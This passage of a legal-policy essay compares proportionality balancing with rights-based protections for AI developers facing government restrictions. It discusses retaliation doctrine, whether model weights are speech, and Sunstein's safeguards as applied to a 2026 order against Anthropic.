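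His example is the police warning about the right to silence, which the Supreme Court had required as a fixed rule. In 1984 the Court made an exception for questions prompted by a threat to public safety, because its earlier balancing had supposedly left that interest out. Developers could expect such exceptions much more often, since model abilities change faster than police work. Jackson is right that proportionality gives people a stable method, so a developer can at least predict the questions and prepare its evidence, even if it may not be able to predict the outcome.

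Rights protect people best against officials who act in bad faith. Judge Lin could rule for Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon without deciding how dangerous its models were, because the government had punished the company for criticising it. The law forbids such retaliation whatever the public might gain from it. Under an open-ended balancing test, the same officials could describe their motive as national security, present a secret assessment and ask the court to defer to their expertise. Aleinikoff recalls that in the 1950s and early 1960s balancing became associated with the Supreme Court's retreat from protecting allegedly subversive groups.

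A rights-based rule provides much less protection if weights count only as tools and not as speech. A company whose release the government blocks then cannot use the First Amendment to make officials show that the danger is real or that a milder measure would fail. It could still complain of retaliation or an unlawful procedure. A European company could demand reasons and evidence in either case.

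The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has proposed three safeguards that could accompany either method. According to Sagar's *Who Holds the Balance*, officials would use cost-benefit analysis to avoid exaggerating a threat out of fear, legislatures would have to approve measures that infringe liberty, and courts would be sceptical of restrictions on particular groups. The June 2026 order against Anthropic would have done badly under all three, because it came without published reasons or clear authority from Congress and singled out one company.

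A legislature's approval is not enough protection, however. Congress had passed the law in *Holder*, and the Court treated that as a reason to require less evidence about the speech the law was being used to punish.
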